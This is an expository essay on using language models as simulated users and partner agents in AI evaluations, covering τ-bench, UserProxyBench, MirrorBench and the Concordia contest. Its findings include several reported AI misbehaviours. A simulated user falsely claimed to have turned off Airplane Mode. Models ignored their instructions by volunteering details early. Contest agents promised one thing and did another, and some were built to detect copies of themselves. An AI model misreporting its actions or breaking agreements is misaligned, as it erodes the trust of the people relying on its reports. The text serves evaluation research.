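Most human proxies in games learn from recordings of people. In tests of conversational agents, designers usually prompt a large language model to play the user instead. The prompt describes who the user is, what they want and what they know. The tested agent's result depends on this simulated user just as it would on a trained bot.

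### The customer in τ-bench

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works. One language model is the agent under test. It reads and changes a company's database through software tools, and it has to follow the company's policies. Another language model plays the customer, and only the customer sees the task instructions. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

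The agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain all the information the task requires. The score doesn't check the simulated customer's behavior, so if the customer forgets about the thermostat and calls off both exchanges, an agent that does exactly what the customer asks will fail.

### What a prompt changes

To change a trained bot's behaviour, a designer has to train it again. But a simulated user's behaviour comes from its prompt and the model's existing tendencies, so changing one sentence of the prompt produces a new bot.

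The effect of changing a simulated user's prompt is harder to measure. Seshadri and colleagues ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from zero to five out of five. They reran these tasks after telling the customer to use polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation. Eleven tasks moved to a different success rate, and overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. The researchers conclude that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt. But if each task's original rate was its true one, rerunning the old prompt would have moved seven or eight tasks by chance, and the overall drop was only three conversations out of 90. Designers should therefore rerun the old prompt before testing a new one, to see how much the results vary by chance.

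The tasks in the middle of the range show how much conversations vary even when the models and instructions stay the same. Trained bots also choose some actions at random, but a simulated user can give the agent different facts in different conversations, and may leave out some that the agent needs to finish the task.

Many simulated users are language models that run on a company's servers, and the company can withdraw them, whereas a laboratory can store a trained bot and run it unchanged for years. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the original τ-bench paper used, but it was no longer available after October 2025. Nobody can now repeat a test that used it as the simulated customer. Models with published weights avoid this problem because testers can keep a copy.

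### Simulated customers and real ones

Seshadri and colleagues tested how the choice of user model affects an agent's success. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks during training.

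They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in the 18 selected tasks. There were about 40 people in each of nine groups, except for one group of 22, and each person completed four tasks with the GPT-4o agent. To compare people with the simulated customer, the researchers used a measure they adapted from work on calibration:

E = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|, summed over the six levels of difficulty

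Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and wᵢ is the share of people's conversations at that level. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its 50% average with the simulated customer. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but E was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it always failed with the simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

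Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks picked for having no successes will look harder than they are. The same effect can't easily explain the 60% level. The average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so selection by chance should have made those tasks look slightly too hard, if anything. But the 60% figure comes from only 15 simulated conversations and has a standard error of about 13 points.

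The differences between groups of people are on firmer ground, because everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Error of the simulated customer (E) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

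The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was significant when the researchers included all ages. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The researchers recruited only White speakers of the first dialect and only Black speakers of the second, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. It does show that one simulated customer cannot predict the agent's success rate with both groups.

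Simulated customers could also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged that the agent alone was at fault in 22 of the simulated conversations but only 11 of those with people. People more often caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions.

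Changing the prompt improved results for some groups and worsened them for others. The instruction to be less polite reduced E by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced E by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya.

### Scoring the user separately

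*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether the simulated user followed its instructions, regardless of whether the agent succeeded. It uses 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven other models took turns as the user.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, each of which had to cite the exact words in the user's instructions that supported it. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria, and Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user. The criteria cover four kinds of failure:

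- giving information before the agent asks for it;
- inventing facts, or claiming to have done something that never happened;
- abandoning the goal, which includes stopping too early;
- withholding information that the agent asked for, or skipping an action it requested.

The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the user met every criterion that applied. Tasks average 5.7 criteria, so even a user that meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, scores only 0.84.

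| User model | Agent's average reward | User Fidelity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 |

The agent's reward varied by 15.2 points depending on which model played the user, although the agent never changed. Reward also did not reliably show which models had followed their instructions. The agent did almost as well with Qwen as with the model that followed its instructions most faithfully, yet Qwen broke its instructions in nearly four conversations out of ten. Across all seven models, the user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

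The simulated user's most common failure was giving information too early, which Jain and Sandhu counted 480 times. The agent's success rate was on average only 4.3 points lower when this happened, and in some combinations of model and domain it was higher. The user abandoned its goal only 134 times, but the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower when it did. A designer who watched only the agent's reward would probably notice a user that kept abandoning its goal, but not one that kept giving information too early.

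### The customer who gave his number

In one telecoms task, Qwen, playing the user, opened the conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," even though the prompt instructed every simulated user to wait until the agent asked for specific information.

Qwen gave the name and number before the agent's first turn. If Qwen had waited, the agent would have had to work out which details it needed, ask for them and use the answers. The agent succeeded and received the same reward as if it had asked. The conversation therefore gives no evidence that the agent can collect those details from a customer who doesn't offer them.

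The effect on a comparison depends on the agents. Suppose an agent forgets to ask in a share s of its conversations and then fails unless the user volunteers the details, which happens in a share d. If it makes no other mistakes, and the two are independent, its success rate is

1 − s × (1 − d)

A careful agent, with s at 0, succeeds every time whatever the user does. An agent that forgets to ask for details 40% of the time succeeds in 60% of conversations with a user that always waits to be asked, and in 73% with one that volunteers the details a third of the time. With a user that always volunteers them, it succeeds in 100%, so the test can no longer distinguish the two agents. GPT-5.5 may be good at asking, which would explain why early disclosure hardly changed its reward. A weaker agent could benefit much more, but Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent.

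The conversations themselves did change. Among successes, GPT-5.5 made an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulated user disclosed too much. This could matter more in training than in testing, because training with such a user rewards the agent for conversations in which it rarely needs to ask questions.

The grading also has weaknesses. In the telecoms tasks, the user can operate a simulated phone, so Jain and Sandhu could compare the user's recorded actions with those the task required. The user missed a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, but 23 of those had passed every criterion. Adding this check would have changed the telecoms scores by 0.9 to 7.0 points without changing the models' order. Each model played each task only once, and a single author reviewed a sample of the criteria and grades.

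A single score also hides which faults a model has. Without the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen would rise from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B would fall from fourth to last. In one conversation, Gemma-26B wrote that it was turning off Airplane Mode. The log contains no such action and the phone stayed in that mode, but the agent still received full reward.

### Sounding like a person

A simulated user can follow its instructions without resembling a person. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores this resemblance, not the agent's success. It uses 795 conversations between people and assistants from four public datasets. For each one, a language model wrote a short description of the person's goal, tone and character. The simulated user received this description and talked to an assistant that had the original conversation as a guide, so that both versions followed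 a similar course.

Another language model then judged the simulated user in three ways. It rated how closely the simulated user resembled the real one, from 0 to 1, picked which of two unlabelled conversations had the more human user, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the simulated user alone. The researchers also compared how varied the users' vocabulary was.

The controls had the judge compare each real and each simulated conversation with itself. Identical conversations should get a similarity close to 1, so a judge that gives them 0.8 is too harsh. These controls can't reveal a bias toward polite users, because both copies are equally polite. Comparing conversations from two people pursuing the same goal would be a better control for that bias.

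The controls work less well for the choice between two conversations. Hathidara and colleagues define a calibrated score as

(w − P) / (H − P), limited to between 0 and 1

where w is how often the judge picks the simulated user, with ties counting as half, and P and H are the results when it compares simulated and real conversations with themselves. Both P and H should be close to 0.5, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If P is 0.50 and H is 0.51, a simulated user that wins 50% of the time scores 0, and one that wins 51% scores 1. The researchers' main comparison fortunately plots the plain difference between w and 0.5.

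With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 itself scored as the most human-like simulated users on all four datasets. The judge may have favoured its own style. GPT-4o's average similarity score as a simulated user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge, and GPT models judged it more favourably than Claude or Gemini did when choosing between conversations. However, Claude's similarity ratings agreed fairly well with human experts' ratings, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.70.

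### Passing one check and failing the other

Hathidara and colleagues also varied how much the simulated user knew about its goal. These are the results on ClariQ, a dataset of conversations in which people clarify what they are searching for:

| User model | Description it received | Similarity to the real user | Picked as more human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Full | 0.213 | 62.0% |
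| Claude Sonnet 4 | Topic only | 0.189 | 83.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 0.010 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Full | 0.228 | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | Topic only | 0.219 | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.067 | 0% |

When given only a topic of three to eight words instead of the full description, both models seemed more human to the judge but slightly less like the particular person they were simulating. The researchers explain that the simulated users sounded natural but drifted from that person's aim. A simulated customer who chats naturally about keyboards but forgets to ask for the exchange would pass a test of human-likeness and ruin a τ-bench task. The drop in similarity is small, though, and on another dataset Claude did not become more convincing with less information.

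The simulated user's 83.8% win rate also shows that the judge detected a difference between the simulated and real users but mistook the model's style for a person's. If people or judges couldn't distinguish a simulated user from a real one, the simulated user would win half the time.

A simulated user could also earn a perfect fidelity score without behaving like a person. It could wait for every question, answer accurately and pursue its goal to the end, yet thank the agent in every message. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39.2% of their simulated customer's turns, against 19.9% of people's. Perfect obedience may itself be unrealistic, since a real customer might well begin with a name and phone number. In the same study, the instructions told participants to open with their email address. That opening would break rules that tell the user to wait, so a tester has to grade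 it against the instructions for that test.

No model took part in both UserProxyBench and MirrorBench, so there is no direct comparison of a model's two scores.

How closely a simulated user resembles a person depends on what the tester compares. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave a language model each person's profile and the same tasks. The simulated shoppers matched the people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. A simulated shopper that always bought would also score 0.9 if people bought something in 82% of sessions. Simulated shoppers like those in the study might help test whether an assistant can complete a sale, but they'd be a poor basis for predicting which product a customer will choose.

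### The Concordia contest

After the 2023 Melting Pot contest, several of its organisers moved to Concordia, a framework for text-based worlds where players use language and a "game master" decides what happens when characters act. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024), agents would meet both familiar and unfamiliar populations, with $10,000 in prizes for the best. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, which had to haggle over fruit, choose a pub with friends, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages and play games on a reality show.

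Every entry used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote the code that controlled what the model remembered and considered before acting. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

The organisers based the background agents on what they describe as common patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation that depends on what others do. They held some of these agents back for the final evaluation and added agents from the top five entries. Smith and colleagues report no check that the background agents behaved as intended, whereas Melting Pot's designers ran each trained bot for 10 to 30 episodes before using it.

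The contest depended heavily on those agents. Its scenarios were meant to reward an agent only if it found opportunities for everyone to gain. A conditional cooperator that cooperated with everyone would defeat that purpose, as the faulty copying bot did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Teams often found that their own agents agreed to one thing in conversation and then did another, and Smith and colleagues report that the language model sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. If the background agents used the same model, they could have had the same problems. Teams also complained that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which upset their earlier results. Any background agent that ran on the old model would have needed rechecking.

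The organisers did validate other parts of the contest. Before it began, they labelled each scenario with the skills it should require, such as persuasion or negotiation, and agents later scored lower where most of these labels applied. This supports the labels, but scores can also be low because a background agent can't be persuaded of anything.

Partners may also have affected the final ranking. Among the 26 agents in the main evaluation, in2ai_megamind had the highest Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head results. In the final, where the leading agents played one another, it had the lowest Elo rating of the six, although three other ranking methods put it fourth. Smith and colleagues caution that Elo ratings can be unstable when agents are closely matched.

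Some teams also tried to identify their own agents, as in the Melting Pot contest. One entry was built to detect copies of itself, and another switched strategy when it classified the other players as colluders. They ranked 20th and 23rd by Elo, so recognising teammates brought no obvious advantage this time.

Smith and colleagues asked a language model to summarise each entry's intended strategy from its code and judge whether its recorded actions matched. They could have used the same procedure to help with the missing check on the background agents, along with tests that need no judge. For example, to check a conditional cooperator in the strike scenario, a tester could script its fellow workers to strike in 30 episodes and keep working in another 30, then count how often the agent joins the strike in each set. The tester would need to count the agent's actions, not its promises, and repeat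 the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.
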